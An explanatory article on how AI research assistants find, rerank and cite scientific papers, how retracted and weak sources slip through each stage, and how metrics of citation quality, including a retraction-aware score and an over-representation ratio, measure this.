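# How AI Research Assistants Pass Weak and Irrelevant Sources into Scientific Reasoning

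## How AI research assistants find, enrich and cite sources

AI research assistants use a language model to find, summarise and cite scientific literature. The user asks a question in ordinary words and gets back an answer with references, or a list of papers with a note on each. Public worry about these systems began with references to papers that do not exist. Real papers can also mislead, because a journal may have withdrawn them or they may be about something else. Human authors cite such papers too, so an assistant's failings need to be compared with a baseline. An assistant transmits weak papers if it cites them at the rate at which they occur in a stated baseline, such as the literature on the topic, and amplifies them if it cites them at a higher rate. Which of these happens depends on the steps between question and reference, and information about a paper's quality can be lost at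 any of them.

### Types of tool

A chatbot without search writes from what the model retained of its training text, and cites sources without fetching them. ChatGPT works this way whenever it answers without searching, and so does a downloadable model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash when run without a search tool. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* (July 2026), the Singapore librarian Aaron Tay considers the fear of invented sources well founded for such chatbots, but thinks the problem is mostly manageable once code checks each reference against an independent record.

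A chatbot with web search, such as ChatGPT, fetches pages from the open web and links to them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system may start a search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. One conversation can therefore contain both answers based on a search and answers written without one, and readers can tell them apart only by the links.

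Literature tools, such as Consensus and Keenious, search an index of scholarly records instead of the web. Some find papers without synthesizing them. For example, Google's Scholar Labs explains how each paper answers the question, but Tay observed in *Scholar Labs Early Review* that it doesn't write a joint answer. Other tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the documents the search has retrieved.

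A deep research system runs many searches on its own and writes a long report with citations. Undermind and the Deep Search mode of Consensus search scholarly indexes, while OpenAI and Google offer versions that search the web. Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* explains that the web versions are slower because they load pages in a browser, much as a person would. The scholarly versions query databases directly but miss sources outside them, such as a blog post that reports a retraction.

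### From the question to the candidate papers

Most tools rewrite the question before they search. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and follow up with a narrower query about a single compound. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system for climate science, never sends the user's own words to the search engine. Rewriting did not consistently improve retrieval when *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, had the model GPT-4.1 rewrite 100 queries.

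At this point, the only information about quality is what the user asked for, and the tool can drop it when rewriting the query. Someone who types "peer-reviewed articles from 2020 to 2024" is setting two conditions, and the tool has to turn both into filters. If it can't turn a condition into a filter, it treats the condition as more words to match. Tay, in *Testing AI Academic Search Engines* (2025), found large differences between tools. Web of Science Research Assistant handled a wide range of such conditions, whereas Primo Research Assistant, a library search product, handled only years and a few article types.

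Tools match queries to papers in two ways, by keywords and by embeddings. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a paper on the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the score is adjusted for the length of the text. Embedding retrieval compares meanings. A model converts every text in the index into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The tool then converts the query in the same way and retrieves the texts with the closest embeddings. Keenious gives the example of a query on teenage mental health and social media, which matches a paper about adolescent well-being and problematic smartphone use although the two share almost no words. Keyword retrieval works better for gene names and acronyms.

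Many tools run both searches and merge the lists. CMIP-Forge takes 50 candidates from each and applies reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each paper by its rank in each list and sorts the papers by total score. Keenious also merges ranks but gives more weight to the search by meaning, and it searches only titles and abstracts.

Neither keyword search nor embedding search measures whether a study is sound. The abstract of a trial with made-up data can contain the same words as the abstract of an honest one, and have an embedding in the same region. A retracted paper that makes exactly the claim in the question is a near-perfect match. The matched text shows the retraction only if the publisher has added the word "retracted" to the title and the index has copied the change.

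Any protection against weak sources at retrieval comes mostly from the index's admission rules, which vary widely. OpenAlex, an open catalogue that many tools draw on, sets no quality bar. Its maintainers argue that users can filter out poor work but cannot add what the catalogue lacks. A comparison of seven databases found more retracted literature in those with open admission, including OpenAlex, than in PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science, which select by venue. The comparison's abstract appears in *Indexing Retracted Literature* (2024), a notice from NISO, the US information standards body.

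A tool can filter such a catalogue itself. In July 2026, Keenious started from about 445 million OpenAlex records and kept 167 million. It first dropped theses, errata and other document types, then some 43,000 sources, including pay-to-publish outlets without meaningful peer review, and then incomplete, duplicate and retracted records. Its copy updates weekly, though, and Keenious warns that items deleted from OpenAlex can take a while to disappear from the tool.

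Many systems then follow citation links from the best matches, adding papers that they cite or that cite them. *AstroGenesis* (2026), an assistant for astrophysics, does this with its top-ranked papers. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers from June 2025. Plain searches with model-written keywords found under 20% of the references, while a pipeline that also followed bibliographies found over 80%.

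Following citation links also brings in whatever earlier authors cited, for whatever reason. Sahu and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS-120B grade the human reference lists for topical relevance, and only 51% of the entries reached "moderately relevant". Many of the others were defensible, such as credit for software or a classic algorithm, and nobody checked the model's grades against human ones. Still, a paper cited for its software can become a candidate source for a question about findings. A bare link also doesn't show whether a paper relies on the trial it cites or refutes it. Denkvitts, Gupta and Srivastava (2026) note in *Eliot* that the tool Scite addresses this by sorting citations into those that support a claim, those that contrast with it and those that merely mention it.

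### Enrichment and reranking

Enrichment means adding information to a found record, such as its abstract, citation count, journal or retraction status. This is the first stage at which information about quality enters as data rather than through chance wording. PaperQA2, an open-source assistant from the research organisation FutureHouse, queries several providers for each paper and checks for retractions. Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*, the tool's documentation, shows a reference to a paper on chemistry tools followed by its citation count of 243 and a note that it is from a "domain leading peer-reviewed journal". Keenious adds a rating from the Norwegian register of peer-reviewed channels and recounts citations to leave out those from excluded sources.

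A paper's retraction status can become wrong as it passes between services. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* describes how OpenAlex took accurate publication data from Crossref, the registry of article identifiers, and reduced it to a single yes-or-no field that labelled some papers wrongly. The error then spread to every service that used the field. Even when it is correct, a yes-or-no field cannot record a correction or an editor's warning. PaperQA2 uses a language model to infer a file's title and identifier unless the user supplies them, and if the identifier is wrong, the lookup returns another paper's status. Copies add to the problem, since authors spread their papers across preprint servers and personal websites, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The report also quotes Tay as saying that most academic search engines do not check retraction data in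 real time.

Reranking puts a shortlist in its final order. Faster search methods compare a query with embeddings computed in advance. A reranker processes the query and each candidate together, which is more accurate but much slower, so tools use it only on the shortlist. Consensus takes about 1,500 papers from its first search and, in its Pro mode, ends with 20. In one Deep Search run that Tay recorded in 2025, 20 queries returned 1,004 hits and citation links added another 43. Removing duplicates and papers without abstracts left 714, filtering for relevance left 573, and reranking selected 50.

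Some rerankers use topic alone. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation and academic search engines* (2024), Tay complained that such tools, when searching broad indexes, missed the papers that a field considers essential. Other rerankers also use signs of a paper's standing. Keenious uses citations and peer-review status only to reorder similarly relevant papers. PaperQA2 has a language model score and summarise each passage. The prompt for that step includes citation counts and estimates of journal quality, according to FutureHouse's *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a system that writes whole papers, ranks up to 25 candidates per query by citation count.

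These signs are poor measures of whether a study is sound. Tay objects that good journals publish weak and even retracted studies, and that prestigious ones favour surprising findings, which are more likely to fail replication. An older positive result often has more citations than the later work that refuted it. A reranker that rewards citations can therefore rank a discredited paper above its refutation, even when the paper's record contains a retraction flag that the reranker doesn't use.

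### Writing the answer and attaching the citations

The writing model gets only a handful of passages, less source material than any earlier step handles. By default, PaperQA2 retrieves ten passages, condenses each to about 100 words and uses at most five sources in the answer. Consensus uses up to 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode. The model can mention a paper's sample size, journal or retraction only if that fact is in the passage, the added data or what the model learned in training. A passage from the middle of a results section usually contains none of these facts.

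Condensing the findings of several papers loses more information. Consensus has a meter that sorts papers into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no" and shows the percentage in each category. Tay points out that this is vote counting, a method that gives a study of 50 people as much weight as one of 5,000 and that specialists in evidence synthesis gave up decades ago. Consensus also displays some study types and journal ranks beside the meter, so a careful reader can recover part of the information missing from the percentages.

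Finally, the tool attaches references to sentences. Code can ensure that every reference belongs to a paper the search returned, and The Agentic Scientist rejects any citation that does not. This check prevents invented references but does not assess quality, so a retracted paper passes if it was in the search results. It is harder to verify that the sentence reports the paper correctly, and OpenAI advises users to check the source themselves. An ordinary reference gives the author, year and title, and has no field for retraction status unless someone has added one.

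### Four faults of a citation

Take the sentence "Exercise improves sleep in older adults", with one reference after it. The reference can fail in four ways.

A model may cite a paper that does not exist, combining plausible author names, a plausible title and a real journal into a fabricated reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from a reference to a real paper with corrupted details, such as a wrong year or a missing author, which a reader can usually still trace.

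An irrelevant source is a real paper that does not bear on the claim or question for which someone cites it. Even an excellent study of bone density in athletes, for example, is irrelevant to a claim about an unrelated subject.

The paper may be relevant but not support the sentence that cites it. It may have tested exercise and sleep in older adults and found no difference, or found a benefit only in women. Citation support refers to whether a source says what the citing sentence attributes to it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures of support into nine categories and labels 1,453 citations, many of which the researchers distorted on purpose. Some errors are crude, such as changing the share of participants with side effects from 30% to 50%. Others are errors of meaning, such as applying a finding about Twitter to all social media. Errors of meaning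 were the hardest to detect for all eight language models tested, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude-Sonnet-5.5. People make citation errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found about a quarter of citations in medical papers were faulty.

Finally, the sentence may match the paper's claim exactly, even though the paper is weak. A weak source is a real paper that gives little or no evidence for its claim because it is retracted, badly done or unvetted. An example is a paper reporting that exercise improved sleep, based on nine volunteers and no control group.

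The usual automatic checks test first whether a reference exists and then whether it supports the claim, but they don't assess the quality of the source. *CiteCheck* (2026) verifies that a reference exists and leaves support to other tools. Those tools compare a sentence with a passage and assume the passage is correct, so a weak paper that is quoted accurately passes both checks.

### What makes a source weak

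A retracted paper has been formally withdrawn by its journal as unreliable or improper. The reasons range from honest error to fraud and undeclared conflicts of interest, so a retraction does not prove the finding false, but the paper no longer counts as evidence for it. Editors can also issue an expression of concern, a milder notice warning that a paper may be unreliable, often while an investigation is still running. Citing a retracted paper is sometimes legitimate, as when a historian writing about the case must cite it, but the historian should say that it was retracted.

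A predatory journal charges authors without doing the quality checks it promises. OpenAlex stresses that no authoritative list of these journals exists, and that some definitions would include reputable publishers who push editors to accept more papers for income. The lack of a retraction is weak evidence that a paper in such a journal is sound. *Retraction Handling by Potential Predatory Journals* looked at 1,511 suspected predatory journals and found that only 46 had retracted anything by 2022, so a filter for retracted papers will pass nearly everything the others published.

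Work is fringe if specialists in its field have examined its central claim and largely reject it. An unpopular claim is untested rather than fringe if specialists have not yet examined it, and disputed if a sizeable minority of them defend it.

A tool that gives a low rank to every paper that is unrefereed, uncited or otherwise obscure will lose good evidence along with the bad. A preprint whose open data other groups have reanalysed may have had more scrutiny than a refereed article. Citation counts depend on a paper's age and the size of its field, so a sound paper from last month may have none. OpenAlex adds that traditional indexes sometimes leave out excellent work because it is not in English or comes from the Global South, and that small studies, too weak to settle a question alone, can show an effect when a meta-analysis pools them. Pooling cannot correct for fabricated data, though,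 or for a bias that all the studies share.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a user asks a literature tool whether there is good evidence that corvanil, a fictional drug, reduces migraine days. A 2019 trial with 240 patients reported two fewer migraine days a month. The journal retracted the paper in 2022 after finding that many patient records were copies of one another. The paper has 61 citations, most of them from before the retraction. A sounder trial from 2023 found no effect and has four citations.

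The tool rewrites the question as "corvanil migraine prevention randomised trial", dropping the words "good evidence". It could have turned those words into a filter that excludes retracted papers, which would have kept the retracted paper in this case out of the search results.

The search returns the retracted 2019 trial at the top of both the keyword and embedding lists because the index still has its original title and abstract. An index that promptly removed retracted papers would not have returned it.

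The tool follows citation links and finds the trial again in the bibliography of a 2020 review. It also finds the retraction notice, which is a separate record. When the tool removes duplicates, it also discards records without abstracts. The notice has no abstract, so the tool discards the only document that explains the problem. A rule to keep retraction notices and link them to their papers would have prevented this.

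Enrichment now works as it should. A lookup for the 2019 trial returns 61 citations, a respected journal and a separate field that reads "retracted: yes". The tool shows a red badge in the list of results, but it does not remove the paper or include the retraction field in the reranker's prompt. The prompt does include the citation count, which lifts the 2019 trial to first place. The 2023 trial comes sixth, so the writing model, which receives only the top five papers, does not receive it.

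The model receives a passage from a copy on a university website, uploaded in 2019 with no retraction mark. It writes that corvanil reduces migraine by about two days a month and cites the trial. If the tool had supplied the retraction notice with the passage, the model could have mentioned the retraction. The closing checks correctly confirm that the paper exists, came from the search and supports the sentence. A few lines of ordinary code could still have read the retraction flag and printed "retracted" beside the reference.

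Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, with tests from about June 2025, describes Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarising papers without a warning, even though their records were correctly flagged as retracted. Tay recommends removing retracted papers at retrieval by default and, where a user needs them, using code to mark the citation and giving the retraction notice to the model. For corvanil, removing the retracted paper would also move the 2023 trial up to fifth place, so the model's input would include a null result when it wrote the answer.

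## How the quality of a reference list is measured

Most tests of AI research assistants score the sources with measures that search researchers developed before language models existed. According to *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), most practitioners still use precision, nDCG and related measures to judge what a tool retrieves for a language model. These measures are based on judgments of which papers are relevant and don't require anyone to check whether the papers are sound, so the retracted corvanil trial counts as a success wherever it appears.

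### Precision, recall and nDCG

Precision is the share of the listed papers that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the list contains.

precision = relevant papers in the list ÷ all papers in the list

recall = relevant papers in the list ÷ all relevant papers that exist

Testers usually compute precision and recall for the top k papers, where k might be 5, 20 or 1,000. A longer list tends to raise recall and lower precision. Measuring recall requires a complete set of the relevant papers. Nobody has one for a real research question, so testers often use the reference list of a published paper instead.

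Unlike the previous two measures, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) depends on the order of the papers. It divides each paper's relevance score by a number that grows further down the list, adds up the results, and divides the total by that of the best possible list.

DCG = sum over all ranks i of relevance(i) ÷ log₂(1 + i)

nDCG = DCG of the list ÷ DCG of the best possible list

With relevance scored as 1 or 0, a relevant paper earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third, 0.43 in fourth and 0.39 in fifth.

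Suppose the five papers that reached the writing model in the corvanil example have relevance 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, in that order, and the first is the retracted 2019 trial. Precision is 3/5, or 0.6. DCG is 1 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 1.93. If at least five sound, relevant papers on the drug exist, the best possible list has a relevant paper in all five places and a DCG of 2.95, so nDCG is 1.93/2.95, or about 0.65. Recall depends on how many relevant papers exist. If there are 12, recall is 3/12, or 0.25.

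All three scores are the same whether or not the journal has retracted the first paper. The simplest fix is to give a retracted paper no credit. The five papers are then marked 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Precision falls to 0.4, and nDCG falls by about half, to 0.93/2.95, or about 0.32, because the first place carries the most weight. If the fourth paper had been retracted instead, nDCG would have fallen only to 0.51.

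The score also depends on how the "best possible list" is defined. Some versions of nDCG use the best reordering of the papers the tool found. The corvanil list then scores 0.91 if the retracted trial gets credit and 0.57 if it doesn't. These versions measure only how well the tool sorted the papers it found, so a tool that found five poor papers can still get a high score.

The discount for rank assumes a human reader, who may stop after the first few results. A writing model gets all five passages at once, so it receives a retracted trial whether the trial is ranked first or fifth. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, that evaluation methods designed for human searchers may not suit language models, and they call the evaluation of such systems exploratory.

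### Whether the sources support the sentences

The versions of precision and recall used for written answers are called citation precision and citation recall. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had human annotators check the citations of four AI search engines sentence by sentence.

citation recall = statements that their sources fully support ÷ all statements that need a source

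citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" counts every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even that the Pope is Catholic. A citation that supports only part of its statement counts towards precision if no single cited source supports the whole statement but the sources together do. For example, if a sentence claims that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and one cited page supports the first claim and another supports the second, both citations count.

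If the answer also has a second sentence whose only source does not support it, and a third with no source, citation recall is 1/3, because only the cycling sentence has full support. Citation precision is 2/3, because two of the three citations support their sentences. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.44. In the real audit, from early 2023, the engines averaged 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision.

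Human checking is slow, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates it with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. For recall, the model checks whether all of a sentence's cited passages, joined together, support the sentence. For precision, it also tests each passage alone, and marks a citation as irrelevant if the passage does not support the sentence by itself and the other passages support it without that passage. The automatic verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

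Gao and colleagues also tried to cheat their own measure by having a system return its top search result word for word as the answer and cite that result. Citation scores were almost perfect, since a passage always supports itself. A system that copied out the retracted corvanil abstract would score equally well. Gao and colleagues also score correctness separately, by comparing the answer with a known one, but this would catch the corvanil error only if whoever wrote the answer key knew about the retraction.

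Newer work has refined these measures but still doesn't test whether the sources are sound. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores the citations of deep research systems on whether the link works, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the stated facts. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, call citation recall the standard measure for such systems. They trace each unsupported sentence to the component that introduced the error by comparing each component's output with its own input. The method doesn't check whether that input is true, so it records no error when every component accurately passes on a false finding.

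### Measures that combine relevance with credibility

Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017), in *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*, found no existing measure that covered both relevance and credibility, and proposed five. The two simplest average any relevance score with any credibility score, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 to set how much relevance matters.

CAM = λ × relevance score + (1 − λ) × credibility score

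WHAM = 1 ÷ (λ ÷ relevance score + (1 − λ) ÷ credibility score)

CAM (convex aggregating measure) is a weighted average of the two scores. WHAM (weighted harmonic mean aggregating measure) is pulled towards the lower score, and is zero if either score is zero.

For the corvanil list, CAM can be calculated as the average of nDCG, which measures relevance, and the share of sound papers, which measures credibility. If all five papers were sound, CAM would be 0.83. With the retracted trial in first place, it is 0.73. It would also be 0.73 if the retracted paper were instead the irrelevant one in second place, which no reader would have relied on. Lioma and colleagues wanted a credibility error to lower the score more when the document is highly relevant, but acknowledge that CAM and WHAM do not guarantee this. Giving a retracted paper no credit in nDCG does, because an irrelevant paper already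 gets none.

Another of their measures works on rank positions. It goes down the list, compares each pair of neighbours with an ideal order by relevance and another by credibility, and multiplies the two errors, so that a document misplaced on both counts costs most:

penalty at rank i = ((μ + relevance error) × (ν + credibility error) − μν) ÷ log₂(1 + i)

The constants μ and ν set the weight of each property. This measure meets the requirement about relevant documents but has another flaw. Five retracted papers in the right order of relevance produce no errors, because none is less credible than its neighbours, so the list scores a perfect 1.

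Lioma and colleagues tried the measures on Google. Ten computer scientists each ran ten searches and graded the top five results for relevance and credibility. Relevance averaged 0.93 by nDCG, but credibility averaged only 0.48 by F-score. This gap can't be generalized to all searches, because the researchers picked queries likely to attract dubious pages, such as "Smoking not bad for health", and the assessors used their own idea of credibility. The test is more useful as an example of how far the measures can disagree. One set of results for "Brexit illuminati" had an nDCG of 0.88 and a credibility score of zero. With relevance and credibility weighted equally, its CAM was 0.44 and its WHAM was 0, but its score on a third measure, a weighted sum of document scores, was 0.985. Like some versions of nDCG, that third measure compares a list only with reorderings of the same results.

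All these measures treat a bad source as worth nothing at worst, but *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) treats a page with wrong health information as harmful. TREC is a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Each question in this track has a yes-or-no answer fixed in advance, such as whether WD-40, a lubricant spray, helps arthritis (no). Assessors grade pages for usefulness and correctness. Very useful, correct pages rank first, useless pages rank above incorrect ones, and very useful but incorrect pages rank last because they are the most likely to persuade.

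The track scores each system's ranking twice with a measure called compatibility, which is higher when the ranking is closer to an ideal one. The first score compares the ranking with an ideal ranking of the helpful pages, and the second with an ideal ranking of the harmful pages.

final score = compatibility with helpful pages − compatibility with harmful pages

On 37 questions, plain BM25 keyword search scored 0.199 for help and 0.149 for harm, a difference of only 0.050. The best system scored 0.350 for help and 0.089 for harm, a difference of 0.261. An entry from the University of Waterloo scored 0.211 for help and 0.209 for harm. Counting only helpful pages would have ranked it slightly above BM25, but subtracting harm leaves 0.002, which puts it well below. The year before, the track had used compatibility alongside the measures of Lioma and colleagues, according to *UPV at TREC Health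 Misinformation Track 2021* (2021).

The same idea applies to the corvanil list if the retracted trial scores −1 instead of 0. The list's nDCG then falls from 0.32 to about −0.02, so the penalty for one retracted paper in first place cancels the credit for two sound ones below it. The size of the penalty is a judgement about how much harm a retracted paper does. The TREC method also requires someone to know the right answer, which works for WD-40 and arthritis but not for a question researchers still dispute. Retraction is an easier label to apply in such cases because it requires no verdict on the question.

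*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades cited web pages separately on eight measures, including relevance, accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. It covers 3,996 sources for 100 queries. Separate grades show what is wrong with a source. However, several of them describe the web page more than the study it presents, so a retracted trial on a respected journal's website could score well on authority and clarity.

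### The retraction-aware score

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper mostly about missing null results, proposes a score for retractions alone.

Rₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ citations that support a claim)

If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. A citation that discusses a retraction does not lower the score, so a history of a fraud case can score a perfect 1. If the corvanil answer cites five papers for its claims and one is the retracted trial, Rₐ is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the answer put the word "retracted" beside that reference, Rₐ would be 1.

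On most questions Rₐ is close to 1 whatever the tool does, because retracted papers are rare. *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that about 0.2% of articles published in 2022 had been retracted by February 2025. A tool that picked papers at random from this literature would average an Rₐ of about 0.998, which is also Chauhan's estimate for a system that cites broadly. With 20 supporting citations per answer, 96% of its answers would cite no retracted papers.

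If one tool averages 0.998, a second that cites retracted papers five times as often would still average 0.990, and the two would look almost the same on a benchmark table. Chauhan recommends the score mainly for contested or fraud-prone questions, where retracted papers are concentrated, and that seems right. But a test on such questions measures the failure rate on hard cases, and does little to show how often an ordinary user will meet a retracted paper.

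The formula has other weaknesses. It gives an answer with no citations a perfect score of 1, and it lets a tool offset bad references by adding sound ones for side remarks. If the corvanil answer added 15 such references, Rₐ would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, even though the main conclusion would still rest on the retracted trial.

Retracted papers in a reference list are easy to identify. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 retracted papers at random, and OpenAlex held 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. It is harder to determine whether a sentence uses a retracted paper as support and whether it warns the reader. The same study examined 32 later citations of retracted papers but could confirm how the paper was used in only 24, below its own minimum of 28, mainly because publishers' websites blocked access. Fifteen of the 24 relied on the retracted results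 and none mentioned the retraction, but the study presents these as individual cases rather than a measurement of how often this happens.

### The over-representation ratio and its baselines

Scientometrics, the quantitative study of publications and the citations between them, offers a measure that doesn't shrink when weak papers are rare.

over-representation ratio = share of weak papers among the tool's citations ÷ share of weak papers in the baseline

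A ratio of 1 means that the tool transmits weak papers at the same rate as they occur in the literature it draws on. Above 1 it amplifies them, and below 1 it filters some of them out. The tool that scored 0.998 on Rₐ has a ratio of 1, and the tool that scored 0.990 has a ratio of 5.

Whether a tool cites too many retracted papers depends on the baseline. Suppose a medical literature tool gives 2,000 citations and 12 of them, or 0.6%, are to retracted papers. The table compares that share with three baselines. The first two are close to real figures and the third is invented.

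| Baseline | Retracted share | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible papers | 0.2% | 3 | amplifies |
| References chosen by human authors | about 0.07% | about 9 | amplifies strongly |
| Ordinary search results for the same questions | 1.2% | 0.5 | filters |

Chance also affects these ratios. A count of 12 is compatible with a true average between about 6 and 21, so the first ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 5.2. At the baseline rate, a test with 200 citations would include less than one retracted paper on average, so it could show very little.

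A baseline of all eligible papers shows what a random draw from the literature would have produced, but the result can depend on how "eligible" is defined. *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction* found that 0.47% of about 523,000 records on infertility were retracted, but only 0.20% of the randomised trials among them. If 0.4% of a tool's citations were retracted, the tool would be slightly below the baseline for the field but at twice the baseline for trials. Publication year also matters, because journals often take years to retract a paper, which makes recent articles look more reliable than they are.

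The baseline of human references shows whether a tool does worse than the authors it assists. The 0.07% in the table is a rough calculation from data in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026). Of 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023, 2.1% cited at least one paper that a journal had retracted by January 2024. Because a typical paper has more than 30 references, the share of references that were retracted is much lower, at roughly 260,000 of some 360 million. A tool with 0.6% retracted citations therefore has about nine times the human rate per reference, although comparing its 0.6% with the 2.1% of papers would make it look better than human authors.

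Many of those authors also cited the paper before it was retracted, so they could not have known about the retraction. Only about 0.5% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year. A fair comparison with an assistant used today would count only these citations, which lowers the human baseline further.

Mohasel Arjomandi also compared 11,788 retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journal and year. In the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many. Human authors thus came to cite these papers less, though they never stopped. A tool that ranks papers by total citations doesn't account for this drop, because the early citations remain in the count.

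Two studies of another trait, citation count, show how much the choice between these baselines can matter. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real papers cited by several language models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, against 50 to 100 for their fields, a ratio of roughly 4 to 20. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared models with human authors making the same type of citation and found a ratio of only 1.3 to 4.5. The models and fields differ, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. But human authors also favour well-known papers, and a baseline of human choices removes that shared preference from the ratio. The human baseline also varies with the purpose of the citation, since authors choose newer and less cited work when they contrast a claim than when they cite for other reasons.

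Ordinary search results can serve as a baseline for a reference list because they show what the user would probably have found without the assistant. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used this baseline for the AI summaries that Google puts above its results. The sources cited in the summaries averaged 0.732 on a website credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the first-page results beside them. By this measure the summaries select more credible sources, although their most cited sites include YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The scale rates whole websites, so a retracted paper gets the same score as the rest of the publisher's site.

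Search results for the same questions are the best of the three baselines for testing whether assistants make weak work more prominent than it was, because most users would otherwise have run a search. They are also the hardest baseline to use, since a tester has to collect and label a second set of papers. A database supplies the labels for retractions, but a specialist would have to grade both sets for fringe or badly done work, without knowing which papers came from the tool.

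### Human reference lists as an answer key

Human reference lists also serve as the usual answer key for precision and recall. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that authors have their own biases, and that a tool gets no credit for finding an equally good or better paper if the authors did not cite it.

Sahu and colleagues also measured how serious the problem is when they tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. The papers were too recent to be in the training data of any language model in the test. The pipeline searched three scholarly databases, followed bibliographies up to three steps away from the first results, and reranked everything it found. One reranker used Qwen3 embeddings. Another, called Debate, had a language model write arguments for and against citing each paper before scoring it. A third averaged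 the two.

The recall of over 80% required retrieving 10,000 papers per query, while plain keyword search levelled off near 15% even with 100,000. With the best reranker, recall was 51.9% in the top 1,000, 22.2% in the top 100 and 9.6% in the top 20. No assistant passes 10,000 papers to a writing model, so the figures for the shorter lists are closer to what a user would get. The pipeline also had the paper's full text, minus its bibliography, while a user may type one sentence.

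Precision in the top 20 was 16.8%, so the answer key counted about five in six of the highest-ranked papers as wrong. To check whether these papers were actually irrelevant, Sahu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B grade the rerankers' lists from 0 to 5, in the same way as the human references, and multiplied the grades by 20. A score of 60 means the paper covers substantial parts of the query paper's subject. For each query paper, they compared the human references with an equally long list from each reranker. The last column below gives the share of listed papers that have an author in common with the query paper.

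| List | Mean relevance | Scores of 60 or more | Shared author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 51.2 | 51.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 62.4 | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Debate and Qwen3 | 62.4 | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Debate alone | 45.6 | 62.1% | 1.5% |
| Plain keyword search | 17.3 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Sahu and colleagues asked whether authors' networks explain the gap between people and rerankers. They report that people cite direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the best rerankers do, but their appendix defines these citations as papers that share an author with the query paper, so the figure measures self-citation. Papers by an author's past co-authors make up 7.0% of the references people choose and 5.0% to 5.4% of those the best rerankers choose, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.4. At greater distances in the co-author network, the difference mostly disappears. Self-citations scored slightly higher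 for relevance than other human references, 56 against about 51, so they can't be pulling the human average down.

The scores are open to objection because they come from a single language model, which was given the full text of the query paper but only the title and abstract of each candidate. The abstract of Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, does not mention any of the hundreds of problems people use it for, and the model gave it 20 out of 100 as a reference in a paper on fine-tuning. PyTorch, a software library, got the same score in a paper on the safety of language models. Both citations are normal and correct. The model was not given the sentence that cited each paper, so its scores could not account for why the paper was cited.

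The comparison also favours the rerankers because, like the judge, they worked from the query paper's full text and the candidates' titles and abstracts. The embedding method ranks candidates by how close their subject is to the query paper's, which is nearly what the judge graded. Debate, which estimates how likely the authors are to cite a paper, did much worse, and its mean score is below the human one. At least part of the 86% to 88% therefore reflects agreement between two similar tests.

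The gap between human reference lists and the best rerankers also depends on the cutoff. A further 38% of human references scored exactly 40, the grade for papers that treat the subject as a secondary element. If papers scoring 40 counted as relevant, the human share would rise from 51% to about 90%, and the two best rerankers would reach 98% or more. The gap would shrink from about 35 percentage points to 10 or less.

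Sahu and colleagues leave checking their judge against human graders to future work, but Hirsch and colleagues' check of another judge suggests how much error to expect. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed exactly with human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the judge and humans and 0.71 between two humans. A judge of that quality can compare systems that differ widely, but can't settle a difference of a few points. Its task was also easier to define than judging relevance, since a source either supports a sentence or doesn't.

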